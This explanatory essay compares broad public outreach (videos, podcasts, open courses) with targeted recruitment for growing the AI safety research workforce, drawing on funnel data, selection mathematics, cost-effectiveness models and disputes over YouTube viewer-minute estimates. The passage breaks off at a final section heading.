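# Broad public outreach versus targeted recruitment for building AI safety research talent

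## How people enter AI safety research, and what the two strategies are

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Technical researchers look for ways to stop these systems from doing things their makers did not want. Some test finished models to find out what they can do and whether they deceive users. Others study how a model works internally or try out new ways of training it. Policy researchers work on rules that companies and governments might adopt. *AI safety technical research*, a guide for people considering technical work from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and academic groups at MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Non-profits and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, employ many other researchers.

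Nobody has an exact headcount, but 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Such figures depend on who is counted. They can miss university researchers who study the same problems under another name, and they can include accountants at AI safety charities. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on safety inside the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

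Kairos, which supports student groups, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026. These are paid, months-long training programmes in which newcomers do research or policy work under a mentor. If the estimate is right, there may be more trainees in 2026 than people who worked in the field in 2025.

80,000 Hours credits much of the growth since 2017 to field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a field rather than doing its research. Examples include running courses, paying for offices and matching students with supervisors. 80,000 Hours also credits the surge of interest that came with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It is hard to say how much each contributed, and 80,000 Hours has a stake in the answer because it is itself a field-building organisation.

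### The route in

Field-builders describe the way into AI safety research as a funnel, with people dropping out at each stage. People often first encounter the field through a book, a blog, a video or a friend. Those who continue do some organised reading in an online course or discussion group. At many universities, a student group organises the reading and brings interested people together. The next stage is a fellowship, after which some get a job at an AI company, a non-profit, a university or a government institute.

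People in the field mention MATS more than any other fellowship. It began as a part-time project of Stanford students and pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Nathan Labenz, introducing an interview with its co-director Ryan Kidd in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, counted 446 alumni around the start of 2026 and called MATS the largest source of trained AI safety researchers in the world. Labenz has donated to MATS, and MATS sponsors his podcast, but no one seems to dispute the ranking. In practice, applicants need a finished piece of research to show. MATS sorts researchers into "Connectors", who define new lines of research and often found organisations; "Iterators", who develop those lines through successive experiments; and "Amplifiers", who help research teams grow. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*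 in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's.

Real careers follow the sequence loosely. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes several. Adam Kaufman followed the sequence closely. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students, met the head of the non-profit Redwood Research at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and then took a job there. Marius Hobbhahn took longer. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI that exceeds human abilities. He studied cognitive science and computer science, started a doctorate in machine learning, began safety research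 on the side with a grant in 2022, did MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A call with an 80,000 Hours adviser persuaded Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, to stop waiting until he was certain, and he then did three research internships instead of a fellowship. Catherine Brewer started with a web search about careers, then went through a student group at Oxford and two fellowships before doing policy work. The grantmaker says she chose these people because they went on to do work she admires. No similar collection exists for people who read the same books and chose other careers.

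Coefficient Giving also ran a broader survey in 2023. It surveyed 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes, or seemed likely to, and asked them to name, without prompting, the four greatest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named effective altruism conferences (the movement tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation), and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic author on AI risk. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding. That last figure is probably somewhat high, because Coefficient Giving found part of its sample through field-building organisations and respondents knew who was asking. The answers also describe 2020 to 2022, when many more people arrived through effective altruism. Coefficient Giving's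 impression is that newcomers now more often come to AI safety directly.

### Counting people, and counting what changed

Field-builders often use two measures when they argue about the funnel. The conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who go on to the next. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with an intervention and what would have happened without it.

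BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, shows how far apart the two can be. It has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time jobs in the field, by 80,000 Hours' account. That is a conversion rate of about one in seven, measured from the top of the funnel to the bottom. But many of the 1,000 would have found their way in without a course. 80,000 Hours therefore supposes that BlueDot made each of them about 10% more likely to join, and arrives at

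1,000 people × 0.10 = 100 careers

as the effect of the courses. The 10% is an assumption chosen for the sake of the example. At 2% the answer would be 20 careers, and at 30% it would be 300, while the conversion rate would stay exactly where it was.

A high conversion rate can also mislead. The founder of ML4Good, a training programme, reports in *Best practices already exist* (2026) that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, and invites readers to discount the figure because the programme is his own. That rate is more than twice BlueDot's, but any programme that starts with keener people will show a higher rate, even if it changes nobody's plans.

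### Broad outreach and targeted recruitment

The two strategies differ in where the money and time go. Broad outreach means reaching large, mostly unselected audiences through videos, podcasts, books, news media and open courses. Money and time go first to producing and distributing the material, then to sorting the people who respond. One example is *AI in Context*, a video series from 80,000 Hours that anyone can watch online, though most viewers will never apply for anything.

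Targeted recruitment means approaching chosen people or places, such as machine learning researchers or students at particular universities. Organizers spend money on travel, venues and senior people's time for a small number of guests. One example is Icecone, a workshop on AI risk held in Berkeley in 2022. Ryan Kidd, then finishing a physics doctorate in Australia, attended and met leading researchers and funders, several of whom later became colleagues. Another guest, Aric Floyd, remembers the spending per attendee as "kind of absurd" and took it as a sign that somebody thought he in particular should work on the problem.

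Some projects are hard to classify as either broad outreach or targeted recruitment. A student group is open to everyone on campus, but someone chose which campus to start it on. MATS accepts applications from anywhere but admits very few applicants. The classification depends on whether the organisers chose the people they first spoke to or let anyone interested come forward.

The strategies also support each other. Floyd, whom organisers recruited by personal invitation, now presents *AI in Context*. Kidd read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at school, years before anyone recruited him directly. The same funder often pays for both strategies. Coefficient Giving's field-building team, 11 people who gave away over $150 million in 2025, supports BlueDot and 80,000 Hours as well as university groups and invitation-based workshops for researchers. Its staff would like to see more videos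 for new audiences and more retreats where promising students meet professionals. People disagree about where to put additional money and time, though hardly anyone proposes to abolish either approach. For example, they disagree about whether a researcher with a free afternoon should record a podcast or spend it with one doctoral student.

Supporters of broad outreach say that it finds people recruiters would not have thought to approach, and that it builds public support, which a small circle of experts cannot supply. Supporters of targeted recruitment say that mass outreach brings in weaker candidates and that the message loses its caveats as it spreads. MATS has published a list of criticisms that many programmes like it have drawn for growing the field too fast: too many aspiring researchers for the jobs available, people who end up making AI more powerful, and an influx of newcomers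 who are naive or defer too readily to established names. It calls these concerns real and important. Critics of targeted recruitment say that recruiters approach people who resemble those they already know.

### The quiet years, and the calls for a movement

For most of the field's history, the quiet approach was the norm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) explains that safety advocates thought a small group of very able people, with enough money and computing power, could solve the problem, and that public attention might set off the race to build powerful AI that they feared. The worry had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014, helped persuade OpenAI's founders to start the company. So advocates took jobs at AI companies, advised officials and wrote long posts for one another.

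Researchers who worried about extinction from AI were careful about saying so, even to other scientists. The professor who initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a public warning about extinction, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that other machine learning researchers were given a "sanitized" version of AI safety that left extinction out. Those who worried about it would drop hints and watch how a colleague reacted. By his account, the mood changed in 2021 and 2022, when language models improved quickly and established professors began asking him what they should do. He had come to think that this caution was holding back awareness of the risk.

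Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits the quiet approach with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Before these reversals, some insiders already had doubts. Asked in a survey in about 2024 what the AI safety community was getting wrong, 17 prominent people in the field mainly said that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the community had put too much into fundraising and back-room deals and too little into its public image.

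Calls for a public movement have grown since 2025. Social Change Lab, which studies how protest movements succeed, described in Waging Nonviolence (2025) what such a movement would need, and observed that local campaigns against particular uses of AI, such as police facial recognition, had not yet joined into a larger one. The most striking change has been at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation in Berkeley, which for decades had treated persuading the public as a distraction. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in March 2026 Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco. Others have started projects with the same aim. Akshyae Singh co-founded an eight-week fellowship that trains video creators to explain AI risk on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.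 John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a non-profit called GuardRail Now, wants ordinary people to raise the subject in their own communities.

Most of these campaigners want voters and customers to pressure companies and legislators; new researchers would be a by-product. BlueDot's aim is different, though a single video can serve both aims.

The best-known opponent of broad outreach is the policy writer Anton Leicht. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he warned that safety advocates were mobilising forces they could not control. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and a vague public sympathy for regulation, and that it could lose both through a badly run popular campaign. He also expects a broad coalition to drop extinction risk in favour of causes that draw bigger crowds, such as stopping data centres. Minh Nguyen, a climate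 activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, has similar fears about allying with wider anti-AI groups, and notes that the two camps already disagree about data centres' water use.

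## When a wide funnel yields more strong researchers than a narrow one

Leicht's warnings are about politics. An organiser who only wants more good researchers has a narrower question, namely how many of them a channel produces for its cost. The answer is a product of four numbers:

expected strong researchers = people reached × share with the ability × share of the able who convert × counterfactual share

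"Ability" here means being capable of strong research after ordinary training. The third number, the conversion rate, is the fraction of people with that ability who go from first contact to a research job. The counterfactual share is the fraction of those researchers who would not have entered the field otherwise. Dividing the channel's cost by the product gives the cost of one additional strong researcher.

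The figures below are invented. They compare an open video series with an invitation-only workshop for doctoral students, each on the same budget.

| Input (all invented) | Video series | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| People reached | 200,000 | 60 |
| Share with the ability | 0.2% | 50% |
| Share of the able who convert | 1% | 20% |
| Counterfactual share | 50% | 25% |
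| Additional strong researchers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cost of each | $150,000 | $200,000 |

The workshop has a low counterfactual share because its organisers invite people who are already close to the field. On these numbers, the video series comes out slightly ahead. If 0.7% of able viewers convert instead of 1%, the series produces 1.4 researchers and the workshop comes out ahead. The workshop also comes out ahead if one viewer in 700 has the ability, rather than one in 500.

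The four numbers are multiplied together, so a 30% error in any of them changes the estimate by the same proportion, and the main concern is the one organisers know least about. Organisers know the size of their audience, because video platforms count views and workshops have guest lists. But nobody counts the viewers who could do the research, and few organisers hear from those who took it up years later. The series is expected to produce four converts before the counterfactual adjustment, though two or six would not be surprising by chance.

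Following up with participants does not remove the uncertainty. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5–10% of participants in the camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams, become safety researchers because of it. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Arb Research also calculated a floor by assuming that the camp had converted none of the people who did not reply. That left 4 people out of 249, or 1.6%. The cost per researcher is about six times higher at 1.6% than at 10%, a much larger difference than the one between the two invented channels.

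Holton, who wrote that assessment, also doubts that cost per researcher can rank programmes at different stages of the funnel. Many people go from AI Safety Camp to MATS, so the two complement each other. If each divides its budget by its successful alumni, both count some of the same people. A video series depends even more on later programmes, since its 1% would be close to zero without courses or fellowships for viewers to join.

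### When the number of places is fixed

Under the formula, reaching twice as many people produces twice as many researchers, but a fellowship has a limited number of places. If a fellowship has 120 places and would fill them anyway, more applicants help only by giving the selectors a better choice.

How much they help depends on selection validity, written r, which is the correlation between the score used to pick applicants and how well they later perform. At r = 1 the score is a perfect forecast, and at r = 0 the selectors might as well draw lots. Suppose also that score and performance are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow the bell curve and rise together in a straight line. If the unit of performance is the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) and zero is the average applicant, then

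mean performance of those admitted = r × i, where i = φ(z) / p

Here p is the share of applicants admitted, z is the cutoff score that this share exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff. The result, i, is called the selection intensity and is the average score of the people admitted. Multiplying by r shrinks it, because high scores come partly from luck or from things that don't matter for the work.

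| Applicants for 120 places | Share admitted | Cutoff z | Intensity i | Mean performance, r = 0.5 | Mean performance, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | 13.6% | 1.10 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 2,200 | 5.5% | 1.60 | 2.03 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| 4,400 | 2.7% | 1.92 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 0.46 |

All three pools are equally able on average. With a selection validity of r = 0.5, five times as many applicants raise the average fellow by 0.35 standard deviations, and most of that gain comes from the first 1,320 extra applicants. With r = 0.2, the gain is 0.14. Better selection can also replace a bigger pool, since a fellowship with 880 applicants that raised its validity from 0.50 to 0.63 would admit people as good as it would get from 2,200 applicants at the old validity.

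Broad outreach may attract less able applicants, but selection can keep them from diluting the programme much. Suppose a publicity campaign doubles the 2,200 applicants, and the newcomers are on average one standard deviation below the others in both ability and selection score. About 111 of the 120 places still go to the original applicants and 9 to newcomers. Mean performance falls only from 1.01 to 0.99, because the selectors turn away nearly all of the weaker applicants. It falls slightly because the newcomers who are admitted owe more of their score to luck, and perform at 0.48 on average, against 1.03 for the other admitted applicants. Staff also have to read twice as many applications without improving the cohort.

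That result depends on the score reflecting the full difference between the groups. A validity of 0.5 means that when one applicant is a standard deviation less able than another, their scores will typically differ by only half a standard deviation. If the same holds for the newcomers, about 28 of them get in and mean performance falls to 0.89, though the fellows are still better on average than those chosen from 880 strong applicants. So the critics are right about dilution mainly when application scores don't distinguish the two groups.

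The example leaves out the extra load on selectors, who have less time for each application if they must review twice as many in the same hours. If this lowers validity from 0.50 to 0.44, the gain from doubling a pool of 2,200 with equally able applicants disappears. The calculation also omits the time rejected applicants spend applying, and the possibility that strong candidates stop applying once the odds look hopeless. Funders might respond to many good applicants by paying for more places, in which case the ceiling rises and the first formula applies again. Finally, the bell curve puts few people at the extremes, and many supporters of wide recruitment think this misrepresents research.

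### If a few researchers do most of the work

Some quantities, such as wealth, are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large cases make up much of the total. If research contributions are also heavy-tailed, a field loses more by missing one exceptional person than by admitting many average ones, so an organiser should be willing to admit many people who won't become strong researchers.

In the fellowship example, suppose each extra standard deviation of performance multiplies a researcher's output by 2.7. The top 1% of researchers then produce about 9% of all output, and someone three standard deviations above average produces 20 times as much as the median researcher. With r = 0.5, fellows chosen from 880 applicants would produce 2.0 times as much as the average applicant, and fellows chosen from 4,400 would produce 2.8 times as much. Five times as many applicants would therefore yield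 40% more research, which could justify a good deal of advertising.

Under the same assumptions, selectors often miss exceptional people. Someone three standard deviations above the mean has a 68% chance of a place among 880 applicants, 45% among 2,200 and 31% among 4,400. A wider pool contains more such people, so the fellowship admits more of them but also rejects a larger fraction.

Bibliometric studies, which count publications and citations, find large inequalities. According to *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (2026), which used Google Scholar data, the top tenth of a university's scientists receive about 65% of its citations and the bottom half about 3%. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, repeat their earlier finding that over three decades the top 1% of Polish scientists produced about 10% of the country's output and the top 10% about half.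 Their new data cover 144,314 Polish scientists from 1992 to 2021. In most fields, the share of articles published in leading journals was two to three times as high for the most productive tenth as for everyone else. This is weaker evidence than it looks because their productivity measure already gave extra weight to articles in leading journals.

Other populations look more equal. The most thorough review for recruiters is Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people*, written for the effective altruism community. It reports that among scientists with long careers, the top 10% receive 34% of citations and the top 1% about 7%. This is probably lower than the 65% figure largely because a university's list includes people who published little or have only just started. The top 1% of career scientists wrote 4.0% of papers, and the top 1% of workers in jobs of middling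 complexity, such as cooks, produced 3.7% of output. A recruiter relying on the claim that 10% of scientists do half the work therefore needs to know which scientists and what kind of work it covers. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law*, dispute the stronger claim that job performance in general follows a power law, a particularly extreme kind of heavy tail.

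### Why hindsight is not enough

All these figures describe careers after the fact, so they do not show that anyone could have identified the top tenth beforehand. A lottery also has very unequal results, even though every ticket has the same chance. Citations may work partly this way, because scientists tend to cite papers that others already cite. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, in which early success brings grants, better posts and attention, and these bring more success. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis studied fighter pilots, Olympic medallists and US faculty competing for research grants. They write that it is unclear when such unequal results reflect runaway dominance and when they reflect skill that had a fair chance to accumulate. Cumulative advantage cannot be the whole explanation because, as Kwiek and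 Roszka note, it does not account for large gaps among scientists who have only just begun.

Even a trait that does predict success may be of little use for finding the top. Daniel and Todd give a simple case. Suppose that

performance = intelligence × luck

where intelligence follows the bell curve and recruiters can measure it, while luck is heavy-tailed and nobody can measure it. Performance will then be heavy-tailed, and intelligence will correlate with it. But the best available forecast for a person is

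expected performance = intelligence × average luck

and average luck is the same number for everyone. So the forecasts follow the bell curve, exactly as intelligence does. Recruiters who chose the cleverest people would do somewhat better than chance, but the enormous successes would still come mostly from luck. The forecasts become heavy-tailed only if the measurable part is itself heavy-tailed, for instance because it is the product of many separate abilities.

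There is some evidence that scientists' early performance predicts their later success. Daniel and Todd rely mainly on a 2016 paper in *Science* by Sinatra and colleagues, who modelled the citations to each paper as a scientist's personal factor multiplied by luck. Luck mattered more for a single paper but mostly averaged out over a career, and the personal factor, estimated from early papers, predicted Nobel prizes better than the number of citations did. In mathematics, each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students marked out of 42, is associated with 4.5% more citations later. At that rate, a medallist who scored 20 points more than another would have about 2.4 times as many citations.

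Forecasts from a publication record are still rough. When Sinatra and colleagues estimated the personal factor from a scientist's first 20 papers, their forecast of a standard citation index was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of the most prolific scientists. The method also counts citations ten years after publication, so an estimate based on a scientist's first six years of work takes sixteen years.

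Studies of scientists' productivity over time have found similar results. *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (2024) found that scientists almost never move from the bottom productivity class to the top or the reverse, even over decades. But top scientists often don't stay in the top class. *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024) cites a study of French physicists in which 66% of top performers were still top performers 12 years later, and an Italian study in which only 35% were after 10 years. These scientists had already built a record when the studies began, whereas many fellowship applicants are students with one paper or none.

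Daniel and Todd became slightly less confident during their review that forecasts are strongly heavy-tailed in most fields. Their best guess is still that forecasts are often strongly heavy-tailed for complex work such as research, though they call this debatable.

Supporters of both strategies can use that conclusion. Daniel and Todd write that if people with unusually large potential can be identified in advance, a more targeted approach to outreach makes sense. Todd's summary for a general audience, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), recommends that employers in such fields spend heavily on advertising and selection, which sounds more like a wide funnel.

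Broad outreach and targeted recruitment can each be right, because evidence of ability appears at different times for different people. Recruiters can see an olympiad medal or a publication record before they make contact, so they can go straight to the person. Skill at designing experiments may show only when someone attempts a test task, so the organiser has to bring in many people and test them. AI safety probably has many people whose ability shows only this way, because it is a young field that draws on machine learning, mathematics and philosophy, but nobody has measured how many.

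### The Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness models

The most serious published attempt at this calculation comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and field-building. In July 2023 it released models, with code, of programmes for students and for machine learning professionals. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures a programme's benefit as the number of quality-adjusted research years it adds, compared with what would have happened without it. One such year is a year of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). Work on more relevant topics counts for more.

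A simplified example shows the method. A programme spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starts work in two years and continues until year 60. Without the programme, all of them would work on topics irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, the group adds 11.6, and a million dollars would buy 58. The full models then adjust for ability, relevance, the chance of leaving the field, and time. These are the results:

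| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize competition for professionals | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
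| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Comparison: fund a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Comparison: fund a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Taken at face value, the table strongly favours approaching working researchers before students, but this result depends heavily on two assumptions. First, the modellers treated research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, reasoning that early entrants shape a growing field. At that rate, six years of research done eight years from now, about when today's undergraduates finish a doctorate, are worth one year today. Second, they counted a professor as worth ten research scientists, and a doctoral student as worth a tenth of a research scientist.

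The social event's enormous figure comes from multiplying those professors by a very small assumed effect, a shift in each guest's later research towards safety. Nobody observed whether this shift happened, but at about $15 a guest, almost any shift looks cost-effective. The modellers also point out that the event could not use much more money.

The modellers described their inputs as "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". The Atlas organisers were too busy to check the figures for their programme, so the modellers used generous guesses. Views about which research matters had the largest effect, and switching between two plausible views could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

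Readers of the student model objected most to the comparison rows. One doubted that paying one scientist for a year could equal 84 research years. The reply was that the hypothetical scientist is ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher and moves to a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one, which gives 100 research years, or 84 after discounting for time and productivity. Another reader found that every ability setting in the published parameter files was one, and asked where the tenfold figure came from.

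How the student programmes compare with simply hiring someone depends on that factor of ten. With it, a student group (140) looks slightly worse than funding a scientist (170). Removing it lowers the scientist's figure to 17, below every student programme except Atlas. The modellers gave participants in the student programmes an ability of only 0.9 to 1.5 times the average, because ability may differ enormously in hindsight but is hard to judge in students who have not yet become researchers. For the scientist, however, they in effect assumed that a funder could reliably recognise someone ten times as able as the average.

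The models do not cover broad outreach. None of the programmes is a video, a podcast or an open online course. The closest is the social event, whose organisers did not choose guests individually, but the guests had already come to a machine learning conference.

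## Videos, podcasts and books as a first step towards AI safety work

Those models leave out videos, podcasts and books, which many field-builders regard as an important way into AI safety work. 80,000 Hours says, without giving figures, that public projects such as its own podcast and video series are often people's first introduction to AI safety.

A book can be someone's first step towards AI safety work without determining much of what follows. Neel Nanda was 14 when he read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which led him to effective altruism, but at Cambridge he still expected to go into finance. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, when he started at Harvard. In an interview for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Coefficient Giving's grantmaker asked him what had mattered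 most. Wu named the students who believed in him and reminded him to apply for things, and did not mention the book. We can't tell from such stories whether either of them would have ended up in the same place without their early reading.

### An estimate in viewer-minutes

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to work out how much attention a dollar buys. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that publishes its calculations so that donors can change the assumptions, and Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted something similar for AI safety. They began with YouTube because viewing figures are easy to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

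quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing by a channel's cost gives the number of such minutes per dollar.

Multiplying the first three numbers gives the minutes people watched. Abramovitch wrote a script to collect the views and length of every video on a channel. Where a creator sent no data, he assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. The cost includes salaries and the market value of unpaid work, minus any income from advertising and sponsors. Subtracting income favours channels that earn money. Abramovitch put the cost of Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, at $750,000 over two years and its revenue at $500,000, so the formula divides by only $250,000. The formula gives no meaningful result for a channel that covers its costs, because the net cost is zero or negative.

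The other three numbers are weights. Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person from anywhere in the world counts as 1, and people who are influential, rich, very clever or at a turning point in their careers count for more. Abramovitch expected most audiences to score between 1 and 10, but said an audience of only the US president might score a billion.

Qf is fidelity, which here covers how well a video conveys its message and how much that message matters. The average video by Robert Miles, a YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about ten years, scores 1. If four minutes of another video are worth as much to you as one minute of his, that video scores 1/4.

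Qm, the alignment of the message, runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the scorer's values. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take up AI safety careers might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development and −1 to one calling for AI to be developed as fast as possible.

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 hours. They compared this with three ways of simply buying attention:

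| Use of a dollar | Viewer-minutes |
|---|---|
| Good AI safety channel, with all three weights | 150–300 |
| Paying people the world's average income to watch | 10 |
| Paying YouTube to promote existing videos | 8 |
| Super Bowl advertisement, no weights | 8 |
| Super Bowl advertisement, audience weight of 3 | 24 |

The gap is so large partly because only the first row includes all the weights. Abramovitch later suggested a weight of about 7 for an average American, based on income, which would raise the Super Bowl figure to a little over 50. If promoted videos reached an audience as good as Miles's, which Abramovitch scored at 12, they would produce about 100 minutes per dollar, and good channels would be ahead of paid promotion by a factor of 1.5 to 3. This probably overrates advertising, because people who sit through an advertisement did not choose to watch it. The figures for paid promotion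 also leave out the cost of making the video.

The estimate also covers only channels that survived. As one reader pointed out, funders deciding whether to support new channels also need to count the ones that failed.

### Robert Miles and the audience weight

The weights greatly affect Miles's score. Abramovitch first estimated that Miles's work had cost $1 million over ten years and drawn 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar. The fidelity weight is 1 by definition, and if the message weight is also 1, the audience weight of 12 raises the score to about 380 weighted minutes per dollar.

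Abramovitch added the audience weight to the formula after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch therefore gave Miles's audience a 12, well above the others. Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, received a 4.

The weight is therefore already based on the belief that Miles's videos produce researchers, so his high score cannot be evidence for that belief. A donor who used the ranking to decide whether videos recruit people would be mistaking Abramovitch's assumption for a result.

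Abramovitch also asked a narrow group of people. Four were acquaintances in AI safety, and he met the other 46 or so over three days at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. He acknowledged that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety. At best, the answers show what share of people near the field have watched Miles. A recruiter needs to know what share of Miles's viewers later enter the field, which could be tiny even if everyone near the field had watched him.

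Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos for YouTube and TikTok, also pointed out that for most of the past eight years, Miles was practically the only person whose channel consisted of talking to a camera about AI safety. Anyone asked for an "AI safety YouTuber" would therefore think of him. His early start may explain much of his fame among insiders, and a new channel that copied him today would have far more competition.

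Abramovitch had other reasons for a high weight. Many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile, a computer science channel on which he also appears, and they tend to be young people who like technical problems. Trading firms pay a lot to advertise to audiences like that. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, suggested using advertising prices as an objective measure of influence, and he estimated that a view of a short video earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long one. Advertising prices would at least avoid the circularity. However, advertisers pay to reach people who buy things, and Abramovitch would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami.

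### Disputed data, and what to count

The creators also disputed Abramovitch and Chen's figures. Miles estimated that he had received about $300,000 in funding, not $1 million. His own channel had 46 million minutes of watch time, and he estimated another 97 million for his Computerphile videos. He calculated that the pair had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include Miles's unpaid work. Miles's correction also counts the Computerphile minutes but not the cost of running Computerphile.

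Trazzi reported that his TikTok clips had drawn 4.15 million viewer-minutes between mid-June and 10 September 2025, about ten times the number in the estimate. Even at the $26,000 cost that Abramovitch insisted on, that gives 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18. Trazzi also found that the estimate credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole channel. About 12 million of those views came from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast itself had about 1 million. He also doubted that podcast viewers watch a third of each episode, since his own most-viewed podcasts averaged 12%.

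Abramovitch accepted that the data were messy and said he was happy to take corrections, but correcting the data would not settle the dispute over the weights. He gave Trazzi's TikTok clips an overall weight of 0.1, partly because they are excerpts from other people's interviews. Trazzi settled on 1.0 after another commenter persuaded him that his first estimate was too generous. The clips are therefore worth 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar under Abramovitch's weight and 160 under Trazzi's.

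Others questioned whether minutes were the right thing to count. One reader would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, because a good introduction puts the most important points first. Abramovitch preferred 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour, since people rarely act on a one-minute video. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by the 80,000 Hours series *AI in Context* at 36 and Miles at 7. When Dickens combined views and minutes in a geometric mean, *AI in Context* came first and the clips fell to fifth. But that calculation seems to have used the old figure for TikTok minutes. With 160 minutes per dollar, the clips would lead the combined ranking too.

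A third reader compared viewer-minutes to the number of mosquito nets a charity hands out, when what matters is the number of malaria cases it prevents. Trazzi proposed getting closer to the outcome by counting actions:

quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view

His example was a video by the channel Siliconversations that did little except urge viewers to email their political representatives about AI risk. About 80,000 views led to at least 2,000 emails, a rate of 2.5%. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI, the campaign group behind the emailing tool, had 1.4 million views but led to fewer emails.

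This measure is also biased, because ranking videos by immediate actions would favour those that ask for something easy. Sending the email takes less than a minute, while Abramovitch thinks that people often need one to three years of contact with effective altruist ideas before they make a large career change. Trazzi acknowledged that some videos may be the first step in a change that takes years. He suggested a more useful check for careers, in which 80,000 Hours could see whether more people came to its advising service after Miles published a careers advice video that links to it.

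The Existential Risk Observatory informs the public about existential risks, mainly through newspapers and magazines. Its founder reported that, on average, 22% of the people it surveyed changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing an article or video, and that the change persisted. From this the organisation estimated that it had changed the minds of about 1.8 million people. The founder thought the audience figures might be too high, since they came mostly from circulation numbers. The 22% may also not hold for ordinary readers, because survey participants are asked to read the article, while many newspaper readers skip it. Even if it did hold, people who accept that AI is dangerous are still far from working on the problem.

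### What 80,000 Hours spent and what it got

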